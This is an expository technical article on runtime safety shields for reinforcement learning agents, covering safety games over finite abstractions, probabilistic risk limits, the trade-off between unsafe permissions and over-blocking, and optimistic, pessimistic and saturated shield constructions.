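# Runtime safety shields built from finite abstractions of learned dynamics

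## What a shield is and what it must know about its environment

In AI safety, a shield is a component that sits between an AI agent and its environment and restricts or replaces the agent's actions at runtime so that a formal safety requirement holds. The agent may be a large neural network whose workings nobody can follow, but the shield is usually far simpler. In the simplest case, it is a table that lists, for every situation, the actions whose danger stays within an agreed limit. The idea comes from work on reactive systems, which are hardware and software that respond continuously to their inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied it to agents that learn. The paper's safety argument rests on a model of the environment, so it doesn't require analyzing the learner's internal workings.

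A shield's main weakness is its model of the environment. The first shields for learning agents assumed that a hand-made model was correct. Newer work fits the model to data, and a fitted model is always somewhat wrong. Some of its errors make the shield allow dangerous actions, and others make it block harmless ones. The main question about these shields is how often each mistake happens and when we can rule it out.

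### Agents, environments and safety specifications

Most shields guard agents that learn by reinforcement learning. The agent tries an action, the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward, and the agent changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Because it learns by trial and error, the agent can cause accidents during training. A designer can subtract reward for accidents, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that penalties do not guarantee safety during or after training.

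The standard description of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions and a transition function P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called a policy. Training changes the policy but not the MDP.

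A safety specification is a formal statement of what must never happen, or may happen only with a limited probability. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a miniature Pac-Man game in which the specification is that Pac-Man and the ghost never share a square. Researchers commonly write such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for describing sequences of events with operators such as "always" and "next". A rule is a safety rule if every violation can be detected after finitely many steps. The sequence of events up to that point is called a bad prefix, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "Pac-Man eventually gets the food" is not a safety rule, because he might still get the food after any finite number of steps without it.

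Because bad prefixes are finite, a small automaton can detect them. The automaton has a fixed number of states, reads events one at a time, and moves permanently to a rejecting state as soon as a bad prefix is complete. The ghost rule needs two states. A rule of the form "whenever a happens, b must happen at the next step" needs three, because one state has to record that b is due.

Alshiekh and colleagues give an example in which this record matters. A controller opens and closes the inflow valve of a hot-water tank, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. Closing the valve breaks this rule if it opened less than three seconds ago, which cannot be determined from the water level. Pairing each state of the MDP with a state of the automaton adds the missing information. A pair is unsafe if its automaton state is rejecting, so checking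 the whole specification reduces to computing the probability of ever reaching an unsafe pair.

### What the shield's model contains

Real environments have too many states to list in a table. A robot whose position varies continuously has infinitely many. An abstraction maps the real states to a finite set of abstract ones, grouping states that differ only in ways irrelevant to safety. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), the agent can use the full state, while the shield receives only the abstract one. Goodall and colleagues illustrate the reduction in states with a version of Pac-Man that has coins to collect. The abstraction leaves out the coins because they affect the score but not the ghost. Each coin is either present or gone, so tracking twenty coins could multiply the number of states by about a million.

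A very coarse abstraction can still be useful. For the water tank, the engineers know that it holds 100 litres, that between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and that between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. They do not know how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so the learner has to find that out. The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues derive forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres might flow in and none flow out. The abstraction behind this shield has only 602 states and no probabilities, but it must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real tank can do. If the inflow sometimes reached 3 litres a second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the tank could flood.

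How much the shield must know depends on the specification. If the bad event must never occur, a list of the possible transitions is enough. If the specification tolerates a small probability of the event, the shield also needs the transition probabilities, or at least bounds on them. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible and has to learn how likely each one is. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also treat the case in which the designer does not know which transitions are possible. They need to know a positive lower bound on the probability of every possible transition, because samples alone cannot prove that a transition does not exist.

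A learned dynamics model is fitted to data and predicts the next state from the current state and action. In a small finite environment, fitting can be done by counting outcomes. If a robot has taken an action 100 times and landed on a ledge once, the estimated probability of landing on the ledge is 0.01. This point estimate does not show how much data it is based on. An interval MDP represents the uncertainty by giving each probability as a range between two bounds.

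When counting is impractical, a shield can use other kinds of model. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that gives a prediction and its uncertainty. A world model is a neural network that predicts futures in a compressed internal state, and a shield can sample from these predictions. Goodall and colleagues present both as options when the safety abstraction is unknown or too large and the designer can do without provable safety.

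The shield's model does not have to come from the agent. In the prototype of Brorholt and colleagues, the agent learns by Q-learning, which builds no model of the environment, while a separate component estimates an MDP for the shield from the same experience.

### Before or after the agent's choice

A pre-shield computes the set of allowed actions before the agent chooses one. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unacceptable. The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a pre-shield that calculates the risk of every state-action pair and gives the agent a yes-or-no mask over the actions at each step. A continuous action, such as a steering angle, has no finite list of values to mask. For these actions, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a projection, which moves the proposed action into the allowed range.

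Pre-shields and post-shields are closely related formally. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show how to convert each into the other. The pre-shield built from a post-shield allows exactly the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. The post-shield built from a pre-shield keeps any choice the pre-shield allows and replaces all others with safe ones.

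Pre-shields and post-shields differ more in practice. A pre-shield leaves the final decision with the learner, but the learning algorithm has to accept a list of forbidden actions, as masked versions of several common algorithms do. A post-shield works with almost any agent, including one that is already trained and has no provision for a shield. During training, though, a post-shield obscures which action led to a reward. For example, the agent may propose to go fast but receive a reward after the shield makes it go slow. Both the survey and the textbook advise crediting the action that the agent executed.

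When the shield rejects a proposed action during training, the learner can be punished for the proposal or given the reward that the substitute earned. Alshiekh and colleagues consider both options. Under either one, the finished policy may still contain unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

When the shield rejects the agent's action, a backup policy chooses the substitute. This policy can be as simple as braking or landing. Alshiekh and colleagues also propose a less intrusive alternative, in which the agent ranks actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

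### A robot at a junction

A robot at a junction J has to reach a goal. It can go slow, which always works, or fast, which usually works but sometimes leaves it at an edge E, from which it may fall.

| State | Action | What happens next | Least possible risk of a fall after this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | fast | goal 0.98, edge 0.02 | 0.01 |
| J | slow | goal 1 | 0 |
| E | fast | fall 1 | 1 |
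| E | slow | back to J 0.5, fall 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column follows from a standard definition. Let r(s) be the lowest probability of ever falling that any policy can achieve from state s. It is 1 after a fall and 0 at the goal. Elsewhere, the risk of an action is the average of r over the possible next states, weighted by probability, and r(s) is the lowest risk among the available actions. Going slow at J carries no risk, so r(J) = 0. At E, going fast has a risk of 1 and going slow has a risk of 0.5 × r(J) + 0.5 = 0.5, so r(E) = 0.5. Going fast at J therefore has a risk of 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01.

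A shield with these numbers allows the robot to go fast at J if the risk limit is 0.02, but requires it to go slow if the limit is 0.005.

The figure of 0.01 is the robot's probability of falling if it behaves as safely as possible after the action, which is how the *Communications of the ACM* survey defines an action's risk. A robot that goes fast everywhere falls with probability 0.02. One that goes fast at every visit to J but slow at E falls with probability 1/99, or about 0.0101, because it sometimes returns to J and takes the same risk again. The excess is tiny here, but it may not be in an environment where the agent faces the same risk hundreds of times.

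The horizon, the number of future steps over which the shield assesses risk, also matters. With a horizon of one step, the shield assigns zero risk to going fast at J, since arriving at E is not yet a fall. The danger appears only with a horizon of at least two steps. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before anything has visibly gone wrong.

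State E is also a problem because every action there has a risk of at least 0.5. If the limit is 0.02, no action is acceptable. Brorholt and colleagues handle such states by allowing only actions whose safety is within a small margin of the safest action's. With any margin under 0.5, the robot can only go slow.

### Unsafe permission and over-blocking

The table contains the true probabilities, but a learned shield has only estimates of them, so it can make two kinds of error. An unsafe permission occurs when the shield allows an action whose true risk exceeds the limit, and over-blocking occurs when it blocks an action whose true risk is within the limit.

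Suppose the limit is 0.005 and the learned model puts the chance of landing at E at 0.008 instead of 0.02. The estimated risk of going fast is then 0.004, so the shield allows it, and the robot runs a true risk of 0.01, twice the limit. If the limit is 0.02 and the model puts the same chance at 0.05, the estimated risk is 0.025 and the shield blocks an acceptable action. An estimate of 0.03 would also be badly off, but it gives a risk of 0.015 and the right decision, because a model error at this junction does harm only when it puts the estimated risk on the wrong side of the limit.

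Reducing unsafe permissions tends to increase over-blocking, and vice versa. Brorholt and colleagues describe an action whose risk, based on the available data, lies somewhere between 10% and 30%, under a limit of 20%. A robust shield, which assumes the worst probabilities within the bounds, blocks the action, while an optimistic shield assumes 10% and allows it. If the true risk is 12%, the robust shield has over-blocked, and if it is 28%, the optimistic shield has allowed an unsafe action. Brorholt and colleagues also warn that an overly cautious shield may keep the agent from gathering the data that would narrow the range, so over-blocking can perpetuate itself.

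A strict risk limit can reduce reward even when the shield does not over-block. The survey reports a demonstration in which a simulated drone delivers a package among buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind pushes it off course. Under risk limits of 0.03 and 0.05 over 20 steps, the drone learned to fly between the buildings. Under a limit of zero, it took a longer route and earned less reward because the shield correctly enforced the stricter limit.

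The two definitions also do not cover everything that can go wrong. Heck and colleagues describe a shield's decisions as safe "within the assumed model", and the model includes the labels on its states. If a dangerous state has a harmless label, the shield will not keep the agent out, however accurate the probabilities. Even a shield that reliably avoids every state labelled "collision" does not ensure that a camera recognises the obstacle.

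### Kinds of evidence

There are five kinds of evidence about learned shields. A proof can show that every agent behind the shield meets the specification in a given model, and also in the real environment if that environment satisfies the proof's assumptions. Sampling can estimate, with a stated confidence, how often the futures generated by a model end badly, but these estimates reveal little about the real environment if the model is inaccurate. Experiments in which researchers know the true MDP but withhold it from the shield can measure both kinds of error exactly, though only in environments small enough for the calculation. Benchmark counts, such as the number of collisions in a video game with and without a shield, can show that accidents became rarer, but they seldom show whether the blocked actions were dangerous. Trials in engineering simulators can show whether a shield copes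 with the dynamics and time pressure of a realistic machine, to the extent that the simulator resembles that machine.

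## Proofs for shields computed from a given finite model

Shields began in hardware design. A complex circuit can have too many states for any tool to check, and an engineer who buys a component from another company may not have its source code. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small circuit that corrects the design's outputs whenever they would break one of a few critical rules. The correction has to be immediate because such hardware can't halt or wait to see what comes next.

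Their running example is a traffic light controller for the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two lights must never both be green, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red for a phase before the green light passes from one road to the other. The researchers planted a bug that broke the third rule only if the last car left the farm road at a rare moment. Their tool generated a shield for all three rules in a fraction of a second, using only the rules and not the controller's internal design.

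A shield that kept both traffic lights red forever would also obey the rules. Bloem and colleagues therefore required minimum interference as well as correctness, so the shield may change an output only if it has to, and then only as little as possible.

Related ideas appeared in reinforcement learning at about the same time. Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, first computed a strategy that leaves several safe actions open and then let a learner choose among them. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues works with function approximation, including the neural networks that replace tables in larger problems, but they say the earlier method does not.

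### The safety game

The algorithm takes two automata as input. The specification automaton detects bad prefixes. The abstraction reads the same sequence of actions and observations and moves to an error state if the model rules that sequence out. Formally, an automaton is an abstraction of an MDP if no sequence that the MDP can produce takes the automaton to its error state.

Each state of the two-player game pairs a state of one automaton with a state of the other. The agent picks an action, and the environment then picks any outcome that the abstraction permits, as if it were trying to cause a violation. The game does not use probabilities, so the environment can pick an outcome with a chance of one in a billion as freely as one with a chance of one half.

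The agent wins if the game never reaches an unsafe state. To find out where it can win, start with the set W₀ of all states that are not themselves unsafe, and shrink it repeatedly:

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states in Wᵢ that have at least one action whose possible next states all lie in Wᵢ.

Each round removes the states from which the environment can force the game out of the current set. There are finitely many states, so eventually a round removes none. The remaining set W is the winning region, and the shield allows an action exactly when all its possible next states lie in W.

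In the junction example, the only unsafe state is the fall, so W₀ contains J, E and the goal. Both actions at E can lead to a fall, so the first round removes E. J stays because going slow leads only to the goal. The second round removes nothing, so W = {J, goal}. Going fast at J can lead to E, which is outside W, so the shield forbids it. The calculation doesn't use the 0.02 probability of reaching E, so the result would be the same if that probability were 0.000001.

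Danger can spread back much further than this. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone flying near buildings in wind, where the removal takes three rounds. The first round removes the cells from which the wind can force a crash in one step, the second removes those from which it can force a crash in two steps, and the third removes those from which it can force a crash in three.

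The water tank has a similar delay. Closing the valve commits the controller to three seconds without inflow, during which up to 3 litres can drain. The shield therefore keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres.

*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) gives a running time for solving the game that is proportional to the number of transitions. Building the game is the computational bottleneck. Alechina and Logan, in the university lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, point out that the specification automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the logical formula, and the abstraction multiplies its size again. Short rules such as "never collide" avoid the doubly exponential growth but not the multiplication by the abstraction. The tool described in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* still lists every state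 explicitly, which restricts it to small state spaces.

### Safety and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two things about the resulting shield. The first is that, whatever the learner does, the sequence of events satisfies the specification and the shield always leaves at least one action available. The proof is a short induction. By construction, every state in W has an allowed action, and every allowed action leads back into W whatever the environment does. A system that starts in W therefore stays in W, which contains no unsafe states. If the starting state is outside W, no shield with this guarantee exists.

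The second is minimal interference. The theorem shows that for every blocked action there is some environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which the action would create a positive probability of violation that no later choice could remove. It does not show that every blocked action is dangerous in the real environment.

The proof constructs such an environment by giving equal probability to every next step that the abstraction permits, so every finite sequence that the abstraction accepts has a positive probability. The shield blocks an action only if the environment player can force a violation within finitely many steps once the action is taken, so that violation also has a positive probability. Any shield that is safe in every environment matching the abstraction must therefore block the action too.

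A minimally interfering shield can therefore still block safe actions. Suppose the actual inflow to the water tank never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, although the abstraction allows 2. Opening the valve at 94 litres would add at most 4.5 litres over the three seconds, so the tank would not overflow. The shield blocks it anyway because at 2 litres a second the level would reach 100.

If the abstraction contains exactly the transitions that are possible in reality, the shield makes neither kind of error at a risk limit of zero. In a finite MDP, W is then the set of states whose least possible risk r(s) is zero, so every allowed action has zero true risk and every blocked action has positive true risk.

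This result depends on tolerating no risk. Suppose one safe strategy turns left at a crossing and another turns right. A strategy that permits both is also safe, because both turns lead into W, which is safe however the agent reached it. All safe strategies can therefore be merged into one most permissive strategy, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, proves that this strategy gives the least restrictive correct pre-shield. With a positive risk limit the merging can fail, because two risky actions may each be within the limit but exceed it together.

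### Behaviour that the abstraction did not predict

The game also needs a rule for what happens if the environment does something that the abstraction ruled out. Alshiekh and colleagues count this as a win for the agent. In their notation, the safe states of the game are

(F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M \ F_M)),

where Q and Q_M are the states of the specification automaton and the abstraction, and F and F_M are the states in which each has not yet detected an error. A pair is safe if the specification still holds or if the abstraction has already failed. They merge all the pairs in which the abstraction has failed into a single "paradise state", from which the agent always wins.

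Without the rule, the environment player could break the model, flood the tank in one step and win every game, so no shield would exist. Bloem and colleagues had a similar rule for hardware. Their shield may rely on properties that the design is known to have, and it can behave arbitrarily if the design turns out to lack them. In their lecture, Alechina and Logan nevertheless mark the rule as a "Debatable choice".

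The safety theorem proves that the system cannot violate the specification unless the environment has first departed from the abstraction. After a departure, it guarantees no protection, not even a weaker one. In the construction as written, a single observed departure switches the shield off. If the tank's level once rises by 3 litres in a second, which the abstraction rules out, the game enters the paradise state, where every action counts as winning, and the shield will let the valve open at 99 litres.

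Suppose the model lacks the transition from the junction J to E. Both actions then appear to lead only to the goal, so the shield allows the robot to go fast, even though the true risk is 0.01 and the limit is zero. This permission is unsafe, but the proof remains valid because landing on the edge counts as a win. Now suppose the model instead contains a false transition from J to E after going slow. The second round of the calculation removes J, leaving no shield for a robot that could have reached the goal without risk.

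*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) similarly warns that a shielded agent that sees only part of its environment may violate its specification if the model's graph of possible transitions differs from the true one.

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a shield performs when an assumption in its abstraction fails. In one test case, a mine pump must run after the water gets high but stay off after methane appears, since pumping could then cause an explosion. The original abstraction assumes that high water and methane never occur together. This was true during training, and a shield that enforced both rules had a success rate of 1.00. When the two occurred together in the evaluation, the shield allowed any action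 in the states where its rules conflicted, and its success rate fell to 0.00.

They found the same collapse in the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. The abstraction assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but during evaluation it fell twice as fast below a certain level. The fixed shield again went from 1.00 to 0.00.

Georgescu and colleagues also tested a shield that detects broken assumptions, rewrites its specification and solves the game again. It kept a success rate of 1.00 in both cases. The mine result is a little less impressive than it looks because the repair also relaxed the rules. The pump no longer has to run when methane is present, and the researchers scored success against the relaxed rules. In Seaquest, the repair kept the oxygen rule and dropped only some obligations to reach divers.

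This kind of repair works only if the error can be detected before an accident. For example, oxygen draining too quickly can be detected while some is left, but if a robot falls off a ledge missing from its map, the error is discovered too late.

### How a shield changes learning

In one of the original experiments, a robot in a grid of 15 by 9 cells had to visit two coloured regions in order without hitting the walls or another agent that circled the centre. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield in 0.6 seconds. The experiment gave negative rewards for violations, and only the unshielded learners received any. The shielded learners also tended to learn faster. Because the abstraction was exact, the absence of violations with the shield illustrates the theorem but does not test how well the shield works when the model is wrong.

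The shielded learner that earned the most reward ranked three actions at each step and was not punished when the shield rejected one. It was the only version that found the optimal path. Learners that proposed a single action, or were punished for rejected proposals, settled on worse routes. Ranking also gives the learner more information per step, because it can update its estimates for up to four actions at once.

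A learning algorithm that provably converges on MDPs still converges when a shield is added, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP with fewer actions. It converges to the best policy that the shield permits. Alshiekh and colleagues attach two conditions to this result. The learner generally has to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's, and the way the shield corrects actions must not change over time. A shield that keeps updating its model during training breaks the second condition.

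A shield's effect on learning speed varies. In a recent test reported in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a patrolling adversary. Averaged over five runs, the agent with a zero-risk shield learned the task quickly because the shield had already solved the hard part of the problem, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary. In Seaquest, Alshiekh and colleagues found no change in performance. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that a shield can slow learning, because visits to unsafe states may help an agent generalise and a restrictive shield can keep it from finding good strategies.

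In the benchmarks of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), replacing unsafe actions worked better than masking them or projecting them into the safe range. For some algorithms, performance also depended heavily on the information the learner received about each correction.

No training method can recover a task that the shield rules out entirely. If the slow route at the junction were closed, the robot could reach the goal only by going fast. Its risk of a fall would be about 1%, but J would no longer be in the winning region and no zero-risk shield would exist. Real machines often have this problem. A delivery drone, for instance, can't avoid every possible collision with aircraft that fly erratically.

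## Proofs for shields that tolerate a small probability of harm

Even where a zero-risk shield exists, it can leave the agent with little useful to do. In one small benchmark of Heck and colleagues, such a shield allowed only 2% of the choices of an agent that pursued reward alone. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) found that Pac-Man games and warehouse robots often had a long-run violation probability of one, so they propose limits above zero. For example, an autonomous taxi might have to keep its probability of a collision below 0.5%.

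When the limit on the probability of harm is zero, a shield that checks each action separately can guarantee the safety of the whole run and still allow every safe policy. For any limit strictly between zero and one, there are environments in which no such shield can do both, even with a perfect model.

### Computing the least possible risk

The usual way to compute r(s), the least possible risk from state s, is value iteration. It starts with r₀(s) = 1 for unsafe states and r₀(s) = 0 for all others. Unsafe states keep the value 1, and each round updates the rest:

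rₙ₊₁(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × rₙ(s′), summed over the next states s′.

After n rounds, rₙ(s) is exactly the least probability of harm within n steps, so a shield with a horizon of n steps can stop there. Without a finite horizon, the values increase towards r, the smallest solution of the update equations. These equations can have several solutions. For example, the goal state leads only to itself, so any number satisfies its equation, but the correct risk is 0.

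If the slow route in the junction example is closed, the robot at J can only go fast. After one round, r(E) is 0.5 and r(J) is 0. After two rounds, r(J) is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The third round raises r(E) to 0.505, and r(J) then rises towards 1/99, the risk of going fast at every visit. A program that stopped after two rounds would wrongly report that a policy can meet a limit of 0.01.

For this reason, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) uses an upper bound β instead. It must equal 1 in unsafe states, and one more update must not increase it in any state. Any function that meets these conditions is at least r everywhere. At the closed junction, β(J) = 0.011 and β(E) = 0.506 meet them, because the update lowers these values to 0.01012 and 0.5055. Interval iteration finds such bounds by tightening bounds above and below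 r. Linear programming would give r exactly, but it is slow on large models.

Jansen and colleagues compute risks over only ten steps. The short horizon avoids the long-run case, where the probability of harm can be one. It also limits the accumulation of model errors and reduces the number of states to examine. Model size was a serious obstacle. One Pac-Man maze had about 10¹² states even without the dots that Pac-Man collects, and the shield for the largest maze took about six hours to compute.

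### Judging each action on its own

The shield of Jansen and colleagues compares each action with the safest one available. It allows action a in state s if

δ × risk(s, a) ≤ the smallest risk of any action in s,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. At δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. At δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. The shield stores the risks in a table, so the designer can change δ while the agent is running. Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering it when the agent stops making progress and restoring it afterwards.

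Unlike an absolute limit, a relative rule always leaves at least one action. But it gives odd results at the original junction. Going slow at J has zero risk, so the rule forbids going fast at any positive δ, however small the danger of going fast. At the edge E, going slow has a risk of 0.5 and going fast a risk of 1, so at δ = 0.5 the rule allows going fast even though the robot is certain to fall. Heck and colleagues also test an additive version, which allows an action if its risk exceeds the smallest risk by no more than a fixed margin. A margin of 0.02 would allow going fast at J and forbid it at E.

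Jansen and colleagues prove that their shield never removes the safest action, so r(s) is the same with and without the shield. The theorem concerns the best policy the shield still allows and gives no bound on the worst one.

An MDP from Heck and colleagues shows the gap. It can be pictured as a path with three icy patches. A robot can walk around the first two but has to cross the third, and each crossing ends in a fall with probability 0.1. The limit on the probability of falling is 0.2. If the robot crosses the first patch and walks around the second, it falls with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so a shield that compares each action's risk with the limit allows the first crossing. At the second patch, the shield leaves out the risk already taken, calculates 0.19 again and allows that crossing too. A robot that crosses all three patches falls with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, which is above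 the limit.

Longer tasks make this worse. Suppose the robot at the junction makes 100 deliveries and goes fast once on each. The risk calculated for each decision is 0.01, which is well within a limit of 0.02 but doesn't include the risks already taken. The robot's probability of falling at some point is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can violate the specification with high probability. They discuss scoring each action by its risk under the worst later choices instead of the best. This would give a guarantee, but it may leave states with no allowed action. If the deliveries at the junction never end, the worst policy is to go fast every time, which eventually leads to a fall with probability one, so even going slow now would have a worst-case risk of one.

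Local rules are still used because they need little computation and often help. A recent example is the threshold shield of Brorholt and colleagues. Jansen and colleagues tested their own shield on Pac-Man. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, it raised the share of training games he won from 4% to 84%. In the largest, with four ghosts, he scored more with the shield but won no games with or without it, because a ten-step horizon was too short to stop the ghosts from encircling him.

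### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

A shield with memory can add up the risks along the icy path, but Heck and colleagues prove that memory is not enough in general. They define a shield as a function that takes a history and a proposed choice and returns the choice to execute. A choice is a probability distribution over actions, so the agent may propose to pick an action at random. The history lists the states so far, the actions taken and the distributions they were drawn from. It does not include what the agent would have done in states it never reached.

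A shield is strongly safe if, whatever policy the agent follows, the shielded policy stays within the limit on the probability of harm. It is strongly permissive if it leaves unchanged every policy already within the limit. The classical shield has both properties when the limit is zero, but for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield has both.

The proof needs one chance event, which puts the agent in a left state or a right state with equal probability. Each state has one safe action and one fatal action, and a policy is safe if its probability of causing harm is at most 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one state, left or right, causes harm with probability 0.5, so it is safe. A policy that takes it in both states always causes harm, so it is unsafe.

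A shield that lets both safe policies through cannot satisfy strong safety. When the agent reaches the left state and proposes the fatal action, the history and the proposal are the same whether or not it would also have proposed the fatal action in the right state. The shield has to allow the action, or it would interfere with the first safe policy. By the same reasoning, it has to allow the fatal action in the right state. The policy that proposes the fatal action in both states therefore passes unchanged.

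Heck and colleagues call the general principle history mixing. If a shield allows two policies, it also allows any policy whose behaviour along each possible history matches one of them. This is harmless when the limit on the probability of harm is zero. When the limit is positive, the mixed policy can exceed it, because the two original policies may each take all of their permitted risk in a different branch.

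The fatal probabilities can be lower. For a limit of 0.1, suppose the chance event causes harm immediately with probability 0.05, leads to the left and right states with probability 0.05 each, and otherwise ends safely. A fatal choice in one of these states brings the total probability of harm to 0.10, and fatal choices in both bring it to 0.15, which exceeds the limit.

Here a local threshold shield is too strict, the opposite of its fault in the ice example. Once the agent is on the left, the fatal action has a risk of 1. The shield blocks this action on both sides, which rules out two policies that meet the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that the rule of Jansen and colleagues can violate even weakened versions of both properties.

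### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since no shield can have both strong properties, Heck and colleagues construct shields that give up part of one.

| Shield | Every shielded policy is safe | Every safe policy passes unchanged | Fatal actions allowed in the left/right example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | No | Yes | Both |
| Pessimistic | Yes | No | Neither |
| Saturated | Yes | No, but no further policy can be added safely | One, or a limited chance of each |

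The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk that the agent has taken compared with the safest policy:

incurred risk = Σ Pr(hₖ) × [risk(sₖ, dₖ) − r(sₖ)].

The sum covers every step k so far, including the proposed one. The state at step k is sₖ, the choice made there is dₖ, the history up to that point is hₖ, and Pr(hₖ) is the probability of that history given the earlier choices. Weighting by Pr(hₖ) makes a risk count for less if the agent was unlikely to reach the state where it took that risk. The shield allows a choice if the total stays within ν − r(s₀), where ν is the risk limit and s₀ is the starting state. Otherwise it permits only the safest actions.

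On the ice, the third patch is unavoidable, so r(s₀) = 0.1 and the allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Crossing the first patch uses 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09 of this. The robot reaches the second patch with probability 0.9, so crossing it too would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and exceed the allowance. The shield therefore makes the robot walk around the second patch, and the total risk is 0.19.

The running total works here because the path has no branches apart from the falls. In the left/right example, the fatal action on the left uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, exactly the allowance. The fatal action on the right also uses 0.5, and the total there doesn't include the risk on the left, so the shield allows both. The optimistic shield still guarantees that, along any single run, the executed choices could have come from a safe policy.

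The pessimistic shield instead assumes the worst case on unseen branches. Let R(s) be the highest probability of harm that any policy can produce from s. The shield adds up how far the agent's choices have reduced R, again weighting each reduction by the probability of the history. It allows risky choices only once the total reaches R(s₀) − ν.

In the ice example, R(s₀) is 0.271, so the robot must first lower its worst-case risk by at least 0.071. Crossing the first patch does not lower it, so the shield blocks that move. Walking around the patch lowers the worst-case risk by 0.081, to 0.19, and the robot may then cross the second patch. The resulting risk is again 0.19, but the shield has rejected the equally safe policy of crossing the first patch and avoiding the second.

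The proof of strong safety assumes the worst possible value for every unseen branch, so the real total cannot be higher. The matching guarantee on interference is weak because the shield blocks a choice only if the choices so far are compatible with some unsafe policy, which is usually true early in a run. In the left/right example, the shield allows only the safe actions. Both shields reduce to the classical one when the limit is zero, and both take little compute because they need only a running total.

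A saturated shield is safe and cannot be made any more permissive without becoming unsafe. In the left/right example, one saturated shield allows the fatal action only on the left and another allows it only on the right. Others allow it with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right, for any p between 0 and 1, which gives a total risk of at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. None of these shields is better than the others in general, so the designer has to decide which safe policies to keep.

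Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit that some policy can meet. The general proof uses the axiom of choice, because there are infinitely many histories and choices, and gives no algorithm. They instead approach such a shield from below, with a procedure that starts by allowing only the safest actions and then goes through a log of the agent's proposals. It adds each proposal to the allowed set if even the worst policy the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The order of the log matters, since accepting a risky proposal with no benefit early on can use up the risk allowance that a valuable one would need later.

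The procedure can also run while the agent is working, but the shield may change only between episodes. If it could change at every step, an episode that reached the left state would lead the shield to allow the fatal action there, and an episode that reached the right state would lead it to allow the fatal action there instead. Each updated shield would be safe on its own, but an agent that always proposes the fatal action would cause harm with certainty.

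### A risk budget carried in the state

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues take a different route in their 2025 paper. They attach to each state s a number q, the probability of harm that the agent may still incur from there on. The agent starts with q equal to the risk limit. At each step it chooses an action, or a distribution over actions, and also announces a budget α(s′) for every state that might come next. The shield accepts this if two conditions hold:

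- The average of the announced budgets, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most q.
- Each α(s′) is at least β(s′), the upper bound on the least possible risk from s′.

After the move, the budget that the agent announced for the state it reached becomes the new q. In the left/right example, the agent starts with 0.5 and must announce budgets before it knows where it will land. It can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which allows a fatal action on the left only. It can also do the reverse, or assign 0.5 to each side and take the fatal action with probability 0.5 wherever it lands. It cannot assign 1 to both sides, because the average would be 1, which exceeds 0.5.

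The safety proof uses both conditions. The first keeps the expected budget from rising above the original limit. The second gives every unsafe state a budget of 1, because β is 1 there. The expected budget is therefore at least the probability of reaching an unsafe state, so that probability cannot exceed the limit. Unlike the local rules, this argument covers the whole run, however many risky decisions it contains.

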